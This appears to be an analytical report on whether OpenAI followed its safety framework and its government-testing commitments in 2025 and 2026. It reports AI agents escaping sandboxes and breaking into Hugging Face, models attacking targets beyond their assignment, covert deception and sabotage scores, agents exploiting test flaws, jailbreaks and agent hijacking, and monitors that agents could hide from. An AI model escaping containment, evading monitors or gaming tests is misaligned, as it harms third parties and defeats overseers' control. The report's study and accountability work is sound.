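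Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. OpenAI says it needs the misalignment safeguards only when a model has both this ability and High cyber capability. It wrote in the system card that it had "recently realized" the framework was ambiguous, and promised to clarify the intended meaning in future versions. A spokesperson told Nolan that GPT-5.3-Codex "did not demonstrate long-range autonomy capabilities" in indirect tests, and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this.

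The framework's text gives OpenAI's reading some support. Misalignment safeguards address the danger of a model escaping control, which the framework describes as arising together with long-range autonomy. The safeguards may therefore have little to prevent in a model that cannot act alone for long.

But "in conjunction with" appears in the description of the risk, while the requirement itself has only one condition, that internal use be large-scale. The framework also lists "Lack of Autonomous Capability" among the arguments OpenAI can make in a safeguards report. This suggests that OpenAI was supposed to use evidence of limited autonomy to help meet the requirement, not to skip it. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said after reading the documents that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me".

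OpenAI would have a problem even if its reading were right, because it admitted it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked this ability, since an earlier, less advanced model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI wrote in its system card that the new model's performance on simulated networks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". US government testers saw the model make progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours.

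OpenAI applied the safeguards against misuse to GPT-5.3-Codex because it could not rule out that the model could automate whole cyberattacks. It did not apply the safeguards against misalignment, even though it could not reliably measure whether the model could act alone for long periods. The two abilities overlap considerably, so treating uncertainty about them differently is hard to justify as a consistent policy of precaution.

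OpenAI had some protection. It had monitored internal use of its coding models for five months and believed the results showed that GPT-5.3-Codex had a low tendency towards misalignment. But the monitoring happened after the model had acted, and OpenAI acknowledged that it would not be "adequate for a Safeguards Report" on internal risks. Apollo Research found low but non-zero rates of covert deception, and found that the model was much better at sabotage than its predecessors, scoring 0.88 out of 1 compared with 0.66 for GPT-5.2-Codex. Apollo had told the model to commit sabotage in short, simple tasks, so the score reflects ability rather than intent. Apollo still warned that such gains might weaken any safety argument based on what a model cannot do.

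The allegation is therefore probably correct on the most natural reading of the framework, though it fits OpenAI's internal use of the model better than the public release, for which the framework required security controls and safeguards against misuse. OpenAI did not publish how many of its staff used the model, but it did not argue in the card or in its statement to Nolan that internal use was too small to count. It deserves some credit for disclosing the weakness of its monitoring, because outsiders would have had a much weaker case without it. But it could have amended the framework beforehand instead of explaining its interpretation on the day of the release.

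The dispute also has legal consequences because California now requires large AI companies to follow their published safety frameworks. OpenAI told Nolan it was "confident in our compliance". The state Attorney General's office said it was committed to enforcing the law but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and Nolan reported no ruling on the allegation. Fortune (2026) reported in July that some experts were again questioning whether OpenAI had properly implemented the same safeguards.

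## Astra and the training pauses of 2026

The Preparedness Framework requires safeguards while a Critical model is still in development. This may be its most demanding promise, because OpenAI may have to stop training a model, not just postpone its launch. The rule first mattered in August 2026, when OpenAI decided that its next flagship model, Astra, might be Critical in cybersecurity. The company was already holding back other work because models it was testing in July had escaped their test environment and attacked another company.

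### The Hugging Face intrusion

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model could attack computer systems. It had switched off some safeguards to measure their full abilities and relied on isolated test environments, called sandboxes, to keep the models off the internet.

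OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) gives this sequence:

- By 26 May, AI agents in a training environment had reached the internet through a flaw in a shared software service. An internal team noticed some of this activity at about the time it happened.
- On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to a cybersecurity evaluation and advised that they did not need to stop the run.
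- On 5 July, staff found that someone or something had taken administrator-level control of the shared service. They took it offline, and evaluations resumed on 7 July.
- On 8 July, agents began using another flaw to reach the internet.
- Between 11 and 13 July, agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems while looking for material that would help them with their test tasks. They downloaded four private code repositories.
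- On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion.
- On 19 July, OpenAI detected suspicious activity in its own systems. It informed Hugging Face the next day and the public on 21 July.

OpenAI wrote that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". This is a mild description, given that OpenAI's staff had seen forbidden internet access in May, let a suspicious run continue in June, and restarted tests two days after finding a serious compromise. Hugging Face had disclosed the intrusion before OpenAI traced it to its own models.

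The account rests partly on work by organisations outside OpenAI. The security company CrowdStrike checked key findings, and METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety research organisation, examined the agents' behaviour. A commenter on their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, objected that nobody should call the work independent, because OpenAI could redact material it disliked and withdraw future access. This is a good reason to ask what the report left out, but less reason to doubt the main facts, since they are embarrassing for OpenAI.

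The number of victims is less clear. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that the models had hacked four other unnamed services. OpenAI's report describes agents using exposed credentials to enter several services but attacking only one besides Hugging Face.

The intrusion did not clearly violate the framework. OpenAI treated GPT-5.6 as High in cybersecurity, but it could argue that a test is not the large-scale internal use that calls for safeguards against misalignment. The company had not yet rated any model Critical, so the framework's development rule did not apply.

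Agents running mainly on the research model carried out a complex attack on a real company, Hugging Face, that nobody had asked for. This resembles the framework's description of Critical, although it is debatable whether Hugging Face's systems were well defended enough to count. According to Constantin, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company was not monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do. The rule for Critical models offers no protection until OpenAI recognises that a model may be Critical.

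### What OpenAI stopped in August, and why

After the intrusion, OpenAI first stopped frontier models in its research systems from running tasks that could execute code or use internet-connected tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company restored limited code execution fairly quickly and then reviewed the remaining work case by case.

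In the same post, dated 18 August, OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. It gave no dates but described the pause in the past tense. If the pause was over by then, it had begun by 4 August, before OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra. The main cause was therefore probably the intrusion, not the Critical rule. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI told reporters that its new safety measures were not simply a reaction to the intrusion. That may be true of the measures as a whole, but it doesn't fit this pause well.

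On the night of 6 August, after several days of tests, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had Critical cyber capabilities. It published this conclusion the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), which also said that Astra had not been involved in the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and began monitoring all of the model's work as an agent, including in training and tests.

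Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the slowdown as required by the framework. Three days later, Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested it might be the first public example of a leading AI company slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns.

OpenAI acted before it was certain, as it had with ChatGPT agent, and this time it slowed work on an unfinished model. But a strict reading of version 2 could require OpenAI to halt Astra's development until it had specified the safeguards for Critical. OpenAI instead let some training and testing continue under the new controls.

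OpenAI could reasonably answer that it had not yet formally rated Astra Critical, or that the controls it announced on 7 August count as the missing specification. If they do, though, OpenAI wrote the standard for Critical after it suspected that a model had reached the threshold, and then decided for itself which work met that standard.

Outsiders also cannot tell whether Astra crossed the Critical threshold before 7 August, while OpenAI was still developing it without the required safeguards. Astra must have gained its abilities before OpenAI's tests revealed them, and OpenAI had not previously monitored all training and other runs in which models used tools.

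The longest delay in August was to OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement-learning run for future versions of Astra. OpenAI kept the run on hold while it trained and tested models on a smaller scale, then restarted it on 28 August. OpenAI says new safety and security requirements were in place by then. Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold on 1 September.

### What the August measures cost

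OpenAI's new monitoring system checks models' activity automatically and passes suspicious cases to more thorough automated reviewers. The most serious alerts go to staff, who are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI requires this for all reinforcement learning and tests that involve tools on any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, it extended the requirement to all use with tools.

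The system uses computing power equal to roughly 20% of "the inference compute being monitored" (inference is running a model to produce output). Constantin called this "a fifth of the machine", but the 20% is not a share of OpenAI's total computing power. If monitored inference made up half of that total, for example, the overhead would equal about 10% of it. OpenAI did not give the real share and warned that the overhead varies substantially between kinds of work.

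OpenAI also said its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". On 18 August, a significant number of Astra and cyber-related jobs were still waiting for OpenAI to move them to more secure systems. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, later said the company had moved 25% of its production engineers to security work around August, according to TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe*.

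These costs are substantial if the figures are right, but all the figures come from OpenAI, which did not publish an estimate of lost revenue. Fortune noted that smaller-scale training and evaluations continued.

### The Critical rating and the restricted release

OpenAI formally rated Astra Critical on 1 September. *Path to Astra* reports that, in expert-led tests, the model found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. Astra also got a perfect score on a public benchmark. OpenAI worried that the benchmark's contents might have been in the training data, so it built a new test from 20 more recent flaws. Astra did much better on that test than GPT-5.6 Sol.

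OpenAI said Astra's safeguards had to cover both misuse by people and harmful actions the model might take on its own. It said the second danger applied to its own internal work as well as to customers' use. In February, by contrast, it had argued that GPT-5.3-Codex did not need the framework's safeguards against misalignment.

Some results support OpenAI's claim that Astra was better behaved than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a set of jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI's other safeguards would still have to stop the rest. OpenAI also built a test based on the Hugging Face incident, using very hard tasks that a model might try to solve by attacking the surrounding security systems. Sol tried this in 56% of runs without its production safeguards, and Astra never did.

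OpenAI designed that second test after the incident, while it was making a special effort to train Astra to stay within its authorised limits. A perfect score on it does not show that Astra will behave equally well elsewhere. The Next Web reported in September that UK government testers saw a pre-release version of Astra attack targets outside its assignment in simulations run with OpenAI's cyber classifiers off.

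OpenAI concluded that the safeguards were sufficient for release but limited who could use Astra's most advanced cyber abilities. A small group of testers would get them first, followed by members of Daybreak Blue, an OpenAI programme for defensive security work. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI warned the safeguards might also wrongly slow or stop other customers' legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity.

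AFP's *OpenAI Begins Rollout of New Powerful AI Model GPT-6 Astra* (2026) dated the start of the release to 3 September, 27 days after OpenAI's first warning. OpenAI says it delayed parts of Astra's development and release, but it did not give the originally planned launch date, so the delay could have been several weeks or only a few days.

### The September pause and how it ended

On 20 September, a research model in training used a network configuration error to get limited internet access, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's (2026) summary of OpenAI's later account. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reported that the model reached another company's chatbot. Infocom, a Greek technology site relaying TechCrunch's reporting, added that users' images had leaked as a result. TechCrunch also connected the pause that followed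 to other incidents, including unauthorised access to government websites.

OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with internal inference. This went further than the August pauses. It was close to what the framework required, because the escape was strong evidence that OpenAI's safeguards did not yet contain its models well enough during development. Whether the Critical rule formally applied depends on the research model's rating, but OpenAI had already rated Astra Critical and included its most capable models in the pause.

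The escape happened 23 days after OpenAI restarted its largest run under what it considered adequate security. But OpenAI detected the problem much faster than in July, when agents had been on the internet for about 11 days before it detected the activity that led it to Hugging Face. This time, its monitors flagged the breach within 15 minutes and a staff member began to review the alert three minutes later, Business Today reported.

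OpenAI also replayed the records of the July incident through the new monitoring system. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This suggests the expensive monitoring is useful, although OpenAI ran the test itself and already knew what the agents had done.

The September pause ended on 1 October, 11 days after it began. OpenAI first told the public that training had resumed three weeks later, on 23 October, in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's statement that reinforcement learning and internal inference had restarted.

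During the pause, OpenAI used AI agents to look for ways out of its own research systems. After July it had reduced these systems' internet connections but kept some for purposes such as logging and authentication. The agents found flaws in almost all of the remaining services. They also found a vulnerability in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, and OpenAI reported it to Brotli's developers.

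OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training without live internet access. Models now practise on stored web pages in what OpenAI calls an "offline world". This restriction has no end date, and Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* noted that OpenAI had not explained which improvements would justify reconnecting the models.

OpenAI gave a limited assurance about the restart, saying that its agents had found no route to the internet that they could trivially exploit while hiding from the monitors. This leaves open the possibility of harder routes. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research separately reported vulnerabilities they had found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said that it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards,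 but the two organisations had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

The end of the pause still caused some confusion. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) reported that OpenAI, in an essay marking ChatGPT's fourth anniversary, cited the September pause as a safety decision that put it at a real competitive disadvantage. TechCrunch asked whether the pause was continuing, a question OpenAI had already answered in October. No outside organisation has publicly confirmed the pause's dates.

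### GPT-6.1 Astra stays on the shelf

In late September, OpenAI also shelved the next version of Astra. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) said that the company had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

If GPT-6.1 Astra was at least as capable as its predecessor, the framework barred its release until OpenAI had sufficiently minimised the risk of harm from the model's own actions. In that case, OpenAI followed the rule by holding it back. This is also the clearest case of OpenAI giving up a planned product because of a safety test. The launch of ChatGPT agent had not shown that it would do so.

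The first report relied on the Wall Street Journal's account. OpenAI later discussed the decision in *Managing frontier AI risk*, its safety account of 18 November. OpenAI has not published the test results, so outsiders cannot judge how serious the problem was or whether the model might have been delayed anyway.

The commercial loss was probably smaller than losing a whole generation of models would have been. OpenAI published a system card for GPT-6.1 Terra in October, and in November its *Safety* page listed GPT-6.1 Sol, but not GPT-6.1 Astra, among the company's latest advancements. Astra was also missing from the recent updates on OpenAI's Deployment Safety site on 24 November.

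### The November account and the missing framework

In November, OpenAI published an account of its safeguards from training to public release, although no rule in the framework specifically required it to. The company said sandboxes alone cannot contain highly capable models. It now combines sandboxes with alignment training, monitoring and a system called Control Room, which can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order. OpenAI said its new process would slow releases but increase its confidence in their safety.

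According to the account, a danger remains because staff can give a model wider access to the internet, company messages, code and infrastructure once OpenAI starts using it internally. The ban on live internet access therefore covers training but not all internal use.

The new process includes safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular purpose. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, OpenAI wrote that developers should be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said it was working on a framework to codify the practice. The proposal is promising, but it is not yet a rule that OpenAI could clearly break.

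On 18 August, OpenAI had also promised to "evolve" the Preparedness Framework to bring its safeguards for training and release together. The available record up to early December contains no new version. OpenAI published several other documents that readers might mistake for one:

- The Frontier Governance Framework dates from May, before the promise, and OpenAI described the Preparedness Framework as its foundation.
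- The document that OpenAI updated on 29 October was the Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, as CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reported.
- The November account explains current practices but does not replace the framework's thresholds and decision rules.
- The anniversary essay proposes safety thresholds for the whole industry, without saying how anyone would enforce them.

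OpenAI set no deadline for the rewrite, so it has not broken this promise. But it has changed its practices substantially, and the April 2025 text is still the latest known version of its rules. Until OpenAI publishes a new version, outsiders cannot tell which of the new measures it considers binding and which it could quietly drop.

### Did OpenAI pay to keep its rule, or respond to its own failures?

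The favourable reading is that OpenAI gave up time and probably revenue to follow its own rule. It slowed Astra when it only suspected a Critical capability, and it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra after a disappointing test. No regulator is known to have ordered either decision. Competitors could keep training, and OpenAI did not know whether they followed comparable standards.

Critics can reply that the largest interruptions followed failures that good safeguards should have prevented. OpenAI's defence of its products strengthens this criticism, because the company says the safeguards it used for released models in July would have prevented the Hugging Face incident. Capability testing is a legitimate reason to disable anything that blocks a model's actions, but tests can be monitored without blocking anything. OpenAI later ran its Hugging Face simulation with safeguards in "observation-only mode",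 and it could probably have done something similar in July.

The Astra slowdown of 7 August and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra support the first reading, because OpenAI acted on test results before either model was known to have caused harm. The two-week pause and the September pause fit the second better. They were sensible responses, but OpenAI paused after its models escaped, so the pauses don't show that it would have stopped without an escape. Anthropic, for comparison, told TechCrunch that its decision to delay the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks was independent of any security incidents.

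OpenAI also controlled when each pause ended and when the public heard about it.

| Work OpenAI stopped or held back | Began | Ended | End announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on models intended for release | No date given | After two weeks | 18 August |
| Astra work below the new security standard | 7 August | Job by job | No single announcement |
| Largest planned reinforcement-learning run | No date given | 28 August | 1 September |
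| Training, evaluation and internal inference of the most capable models | 20 September | 1 October | 23 October |
| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Late September | No release found by 24 November | None |

This was consistent with the framework, which gives OpenAI's leadership the final decision. It also means the public has to trust the company on the most important question, whether the safeguards were good enough when work resumed. The September escape shows that OpenAI's judgement in August was at least partly wrong.

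OpenAI has since given outsiders a larger role. On 16 November it signed agreements for Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire to assess its models and safeguards during training and internal use. Apollo will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the arrangement falls short of Altman's September pledge to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access. The assessors can report what they find, but OpenAI still decides whether to stop or restart a training run.

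On the day OpenAI signed those agreements, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed a lawsuit alleging that the company had failed to adequately contain its experimental AI systems. OpenAI disputes the allegations. If the case goes ahead, a court may examine OpenAI's June and July decisions using internal records that the company has not published.

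## Pre-release access for US and UK government testers

Since 2024, OpenAI has let two government bodies examine some of its models before release: CAISI, which was called the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI) until 2025, and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Both have published a few findings of their own, so readers do not have to rely entirely on OpenAI's account.

### What the agreements provide

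According to NIST, OpenAI's August 2024 memorandum with the US institute provides for access to major new models before and after release, and for joint research on how to evaluate models and reduce their risks. The institute planned to suggest safety improvements to OpenAI, working closely with its British counterpart.

By May 2026 the two sides had renegotiated the memorandum. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) quotes a spokesperson calling the partnership "ongoing". NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says that CAISI's agreements with AI companies support information sharing, tests in classified environments and "voluntary product improvements". CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased.

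Less is public about the British arrangement. OpenAI describes it as a voluntary agreement, and UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* also uses the word "voluntary".

Neither institute has a publicly known right to delay a release. NIST mentioned no such power in 2024 or 2026. TechRepublic's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* noted that a company faces no penalty for breaking a voluntary memorandum, in contrast to SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that did include penalties. On the published terms, OpenAI could release a model despite a worrying result from a government tester, constrained only by its own Preparedness Framework and the Seoul commitments.

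It is less clear whether the institutes can publish freely. When the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, asked OpenAI about outside testing of o3, OpenAI named both government institutes among the testers. It said that outsiders could publish whatever they found by testing the released model, but needed OpenAI's approval to publish results from before the release.

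OpenAI's contracts with private testers contain a similar rule. Excerpts that OpenAI published in November 2025 require testers to submit their work for written approval before publication, and treat the output of an unreleased model as confidential. OpenAI discusses its work with CAISI and UK AISI separately from these contracts, so the government bodies may have better terms, but its answer about o3 made no exception for them.

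The institutes also have no publicly known right to demand a particular version of a model. This matters because testers can miss dangerous capabilities if the model refuses their requests. NIST wrote that developers "frequently" supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards, which suggests they sometimes do not.

OpenAI's promise to give the US institute access is therefore specific enough to check in individual cases, but it requires fairly little. OpenAI could keep it by letting the institute briefly test an early version, even if the test had no effect on the launch.

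### The joint evaluation of o1

The best-documented case is o1, the reasoning model OpenAI released on 5 December 2024, about three months after it signed the US memorandum. Before the release, the two institutes tested a version of o1 and gave OpenAI their initial findings. They published the results on 18 December.

US AISI and UK AISI (2024) describe separate tests of o1 in three domains: cyber, biology, and software and AI development. They compared o1 with four models that were already public: OpenAI's o1-preview and GPT-4o, and two versions of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If o1 did no better than these models, releasing it would probably add little danger in the areas tested.

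The institutes used two main methods. In some tests, o1 answered lists of questions with known answers. In others, it worked as an agent, using a set of software tools to carry out a task step by step until it succeeded or reached the step limit. Staff first ran trial versions of the tests to find faults that held the model back, then adjusted the prompts and software and ran the full set. They then fixed further faults and ran the full set again.

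The government testers of o1 had help from specialists at other US agencies, a group few private testers could assemble. According to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, cyber experts from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency read records of the model's attempts, and experts from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with biology.

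| Domain | Tester | Test | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | US AISI | 40 public hacking challenges | 45% | 35% |
| Cyber | UK AISI | Challenges at "technical non-expert" level | 79% | 90% |
| Cyber | UK AISI | Challenges at "cybersecurity apprentice" level | 46% or 36% | 46% |
| Biology | US AISI | Multiple-choice research questions | Generally comparable | Generally comparable |
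| Software and AI | US AISI | Improving machine-learning models | 48% | 49% |
| Software and AI | UK AISI | Software engineering | 50% | 67% |
| Software and AI | UK AISI | General reasoning | 57% | 58% |

The third row has two figures because the official documents differ. The technical report lists o1's score on the apprentice challenges as 46%, level with the best comparison model, while NIST's summary lists it as 36%.

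The cyber percentages count a challenge as solved if the model succeeded in at least one of ten attempts. By this measure, o1 solved 18 of the 40 challenges in the US set, and the best comparison model solved 14. With so few challenges, the institutes' formula gives a standard error of about eight percentage points for o1's score, so its lead is only suggestive. It is more informative that o1 solved every challenge that any comparison model had solved, plus three in cryptography that none of them had.

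US AISI found that o1 answered biology questions better when it could use specialist software, particularly questions about DNA and protein sequences. UK AISI also tested o1 in biology but did not publish its findings.

Overall, the institutes judged o1 largely on par with the comparison models, apart from its additional ability in cryptography. This broadly supports OpenAI's low cybersecurity rating for the model. It is less informative about the medium rating for biological and chemical threats, because the published tests did not measure how much o1 could help someone make a weapon.

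The version the institutes received had trouble calling tools and formatting its output, which weakens the comparison and may explain some of its poor results in software engineering. Staff adapted their software to help it recover from errors, but warned that a version better suited to using tools might do better on many tests. The tested version also lacked some of the safeguards OpenAI planned for the public release. This helps in measuring dangerous abilities, but it means the results cannot show how well the released product was protected.

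The institutes also spent much less on each task than a person would have cost. An attacker with a larger budget could let the model try more often. The institutes called their findings preliminary for this reason and because they had only a "limited period" of access. They added that nobody should read the results as a verdict on whether o1 was safe or fit for release.

The evaluation is strong evidence that OpenAI kept its promise in this case, because both governments confirm that they had access before release and could report what they found. OpenAI had left the results out of its own system card, so the public would not have seen them without the institutes' report. But the report came out 13 days after o1's release.

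### How long testers had

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving its staff and outside groups only days to test new models, compared with months for earlier ones. OpenAI replied that automated tests and other efficiencies had made its evaluations faster. METR, which tested o3 before its release that month, wrote that it had done so in a relatively short time and with simple agent software, and that more effort might have drawn better performance from the model.

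OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that the longest continuous access any outside tester had to o3 before release was "more than two weeks". The next option was "more than three weeks", which suggests that the longest access lasted between two and three weeks. This is consistent with the press reports, since other testers could easily have had only a few days.

In the same survey, the Chinese developer Zhipu AI claimed that its longest test lasted more than three weeks but would not name its testers. Elon Musk's company xAI said it had arranged no outside testing before release. OpenAI named its testers and what each had examined, which makes its answer easier to check than Zhipu's.

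OpenAI also told the institute that testers could send more queries than ordinary customers but still faced limits. At least one tester had a helpful-only version of the model. Both kinds of access are useful, and testers with a helpful-only model can learn more in the same time because they don't have to get past refusals.

Even so, OpenAI has since published evidence that a rushed test can mislead. *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites an experiment in which UK AISI raised the limit on how much text a model could process during simulated cyberattacks from 10 million to 100 million tokens (word fragments). Performance rose by up to 59% and was still rising at the higher limit, so a tester who stopped at 10 million tokens would have underestimated the danger.

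Tests can also overstate a model's ability. When METR tested GPT-5.4, the first results suggested that it could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Reviewers then read the records and found that some successes came from exploiting flaws in the test. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about six hours. Automation can speed up testing, as OpenAI said, but in this case it took human reviewers to find the error.

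The announced terms of the US agreement set no minimum test period, so OpenAI did not break the agreement by giving testers a few days. The critics' complaint applies better to the commitment itself, since a promise to allow testing before release is worth much less if the company can decide how much testing to allow before launch.

### How government testing changed ChatGPT agent

UK AISI's work on ChatGPT agent avoided much of this problem because OpenAI did not tie it to a single launch. The work began in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT agent in July and GPT-5 in August. The institutes had measured o1's capabilities, but this time UK AISI attacked the safeguards meant to stop people from using the model to make biological weapons.

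OpenAI gave UK AISI access that no customer has. The testers saw prototypes of the safeguards, OpenAI's internal policy on biological misuse, and the private reasoning of its automated monitors. They also used helpful-only models. OpenAI switched off some protections so that the testers could examine others separately, and suspended the system that would normally have banned their accounts.

UK AISI attacked the system in rounds, and OpenAI strengthened it between rounds. According to OpenAI, UK AISI found seven universal attacks over four rounds. The first tests ran on o3 with an earlier set of safeguards, and the attacks also worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent. OpenAI says it patched all seven.

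OpenAI later said that the two teams met roughly once a week and that UK AISI submitted more than a dozen reports of weaknesses. It said it responded by retraining parts of its monitoring, changing how it enforced its policies and altering the product's configuration. Some of the configuration faults had let harmful content in or out without triggering moderation.

UK AISI found the seven attacks more easily than a criminal would have, because ordinary attackers cannot read the monitors' reasoning and would risk a ban with every attempt. But UK AISI was one team working for a few months, and a released product faces many attackers for years. Soon afterwards, UK AISI found a jailbreak that got past every layer of GPT-5's safeguards, which shows that patching the first seven had not removed the underlying weakness.

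OpenAI writes that, by the end, UK AISI thought the safeguards were substantially stronger. In a short note published a day later, UK AISI confirmed that OpenAI had provided "in-depth model access", including non-public tools and details of the safeguards, and directed readers to OpenAI's account. UK AISI did not give the number of attacks or confirm that the patches worked. The access is therefore well confirmed, but the claim that OpenAI fixed everything still relies mainly on OpenAI's own account.

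CAISI tested whether someone could take over ChatGPT agent while it was working for a user. Early access helped CAISI understand how the product was built, and it then attacked the released version. It found two previously unknown flaws that, under certain conditions, could have let a skilled attacker control the computer the agent was using for that session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in.

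At first CAISI thought other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. It then combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking AI agents, and the full attack worked about half the time. OpenAI says it fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them.

This is a good result for users but only partly a success for pre-release testing, because CAISI found the flaws in a product OpenAI had already launched. It shows why the agreement's second half, access after release, is worth having.

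NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) confirms that CAISI worked with OpenAI to identify security problems and that improvements followed. It lists no flaws, success rates or repair times and refers readers to OpenAI's post, so OpenAI is the only source for the details.

### Access to later models

OpenAI continued to give both institutes access as its models became more capable, and the focus shifted towards cybersecurity.

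| Model | Tester | Domain | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | US AISI and UK AISI | Cyber and biology for both; UK AISI also tested chemistry, autonomy and early safeguards | OpenAI confirmed the access; UK AISI published no separate post |
| ChatGPT agent | UK AISI | Safeguards against biological misuse | Seven universal attacks |
| ChatGPT agent | CAISI | Security against hijacking | Two flaws, combined in an attack that worked about half the time |
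| GPT-5 | UK AISI | Safeguards against biological misuse | One jailbreak that evaded every layer |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | UK AISI | Safeguards against cyber misuse | One universal jailbreak, found in about ten hours |
| GPT-5.5 | UK AISI | Cyber ability and safeguards | Completed a multi-step attack simulation; one universal jailbreak |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | CAISI | Government review before general release | Administration approved the release |
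| GPT-6 Astra | UK AISI | Unrequested attacks in simulations | Completed one in 29.2% of runs |

UK AISI found a way through the safeguards in four of these models. Despite this poor record for the safeguards, the testing arrangement worked well, since OpenAI kept inviting UK AISI back. OpenAI also disclosed the failures, usually in the system card.

Part of the evidence for GPT-5.5 comes from UK AISI rather than OpenAI. *Updates on AISI's work*, a list of the institute's posts, describes the model as one of the strongest it had tested on cyber tasks and the second to complete one of its multi-step attack simulations from start to finish. OpenAI reported that the institute's experts found a universal jailbreak that worked on the malicious cyber requests OpenAI had supplied, and that they used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to help build the software for the attack.

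The government testers still rarely published their own accounts of testing OpenAI's models. As of late October 2026, UK AISI's list included separate posts about its tests of only three OpenAI models: o1, GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. For the others, the public mostly has OpenAI's summaries. CAISI has not broken down its total of more than 40 evaluations by company or model, so outsiders can confirm that OpenAI provided access in particular cases, but not that it did so for every major model.

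OpenAI's promise of access would also have little effect if governments stopped asking to test its models. Axios reported that many had expected CAISI to shift from safety towards speeding up AI development after the change of administration in 2025. It also reported that a new director lost the post after four days in 2026. CAISI kept testing through both episodes.

### GPT-5.6 Sol: a release that waited for approval

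In June 2026 the US government affected the timing of an OpenAI release. OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June but offered it only to a small group of partners. OpenAI said it had shown the government its plans and the model's abilities in advance and was limiting access "at their request".

OpenAI sent the government the names of proposed customers and received feedback on them, according to *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026). It started with roughly 20 partners (Quartz, 2026). CAISI evaluated the model, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer its questions. The administration then approved a broad release, which began on 9 July, 13 days after the announcement.

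This was much more than the 2024 memorandum required. It also went further than an executive order President Trump had signed on 2 June. The order told agencies to design a voluntary scheme in which developers could give the government up to 30 days with a powerful model before trusted partners received it. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, a law firm's summary, notes that the order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing or clearance. The scheme did not yet exist when OpenAI limited the release.

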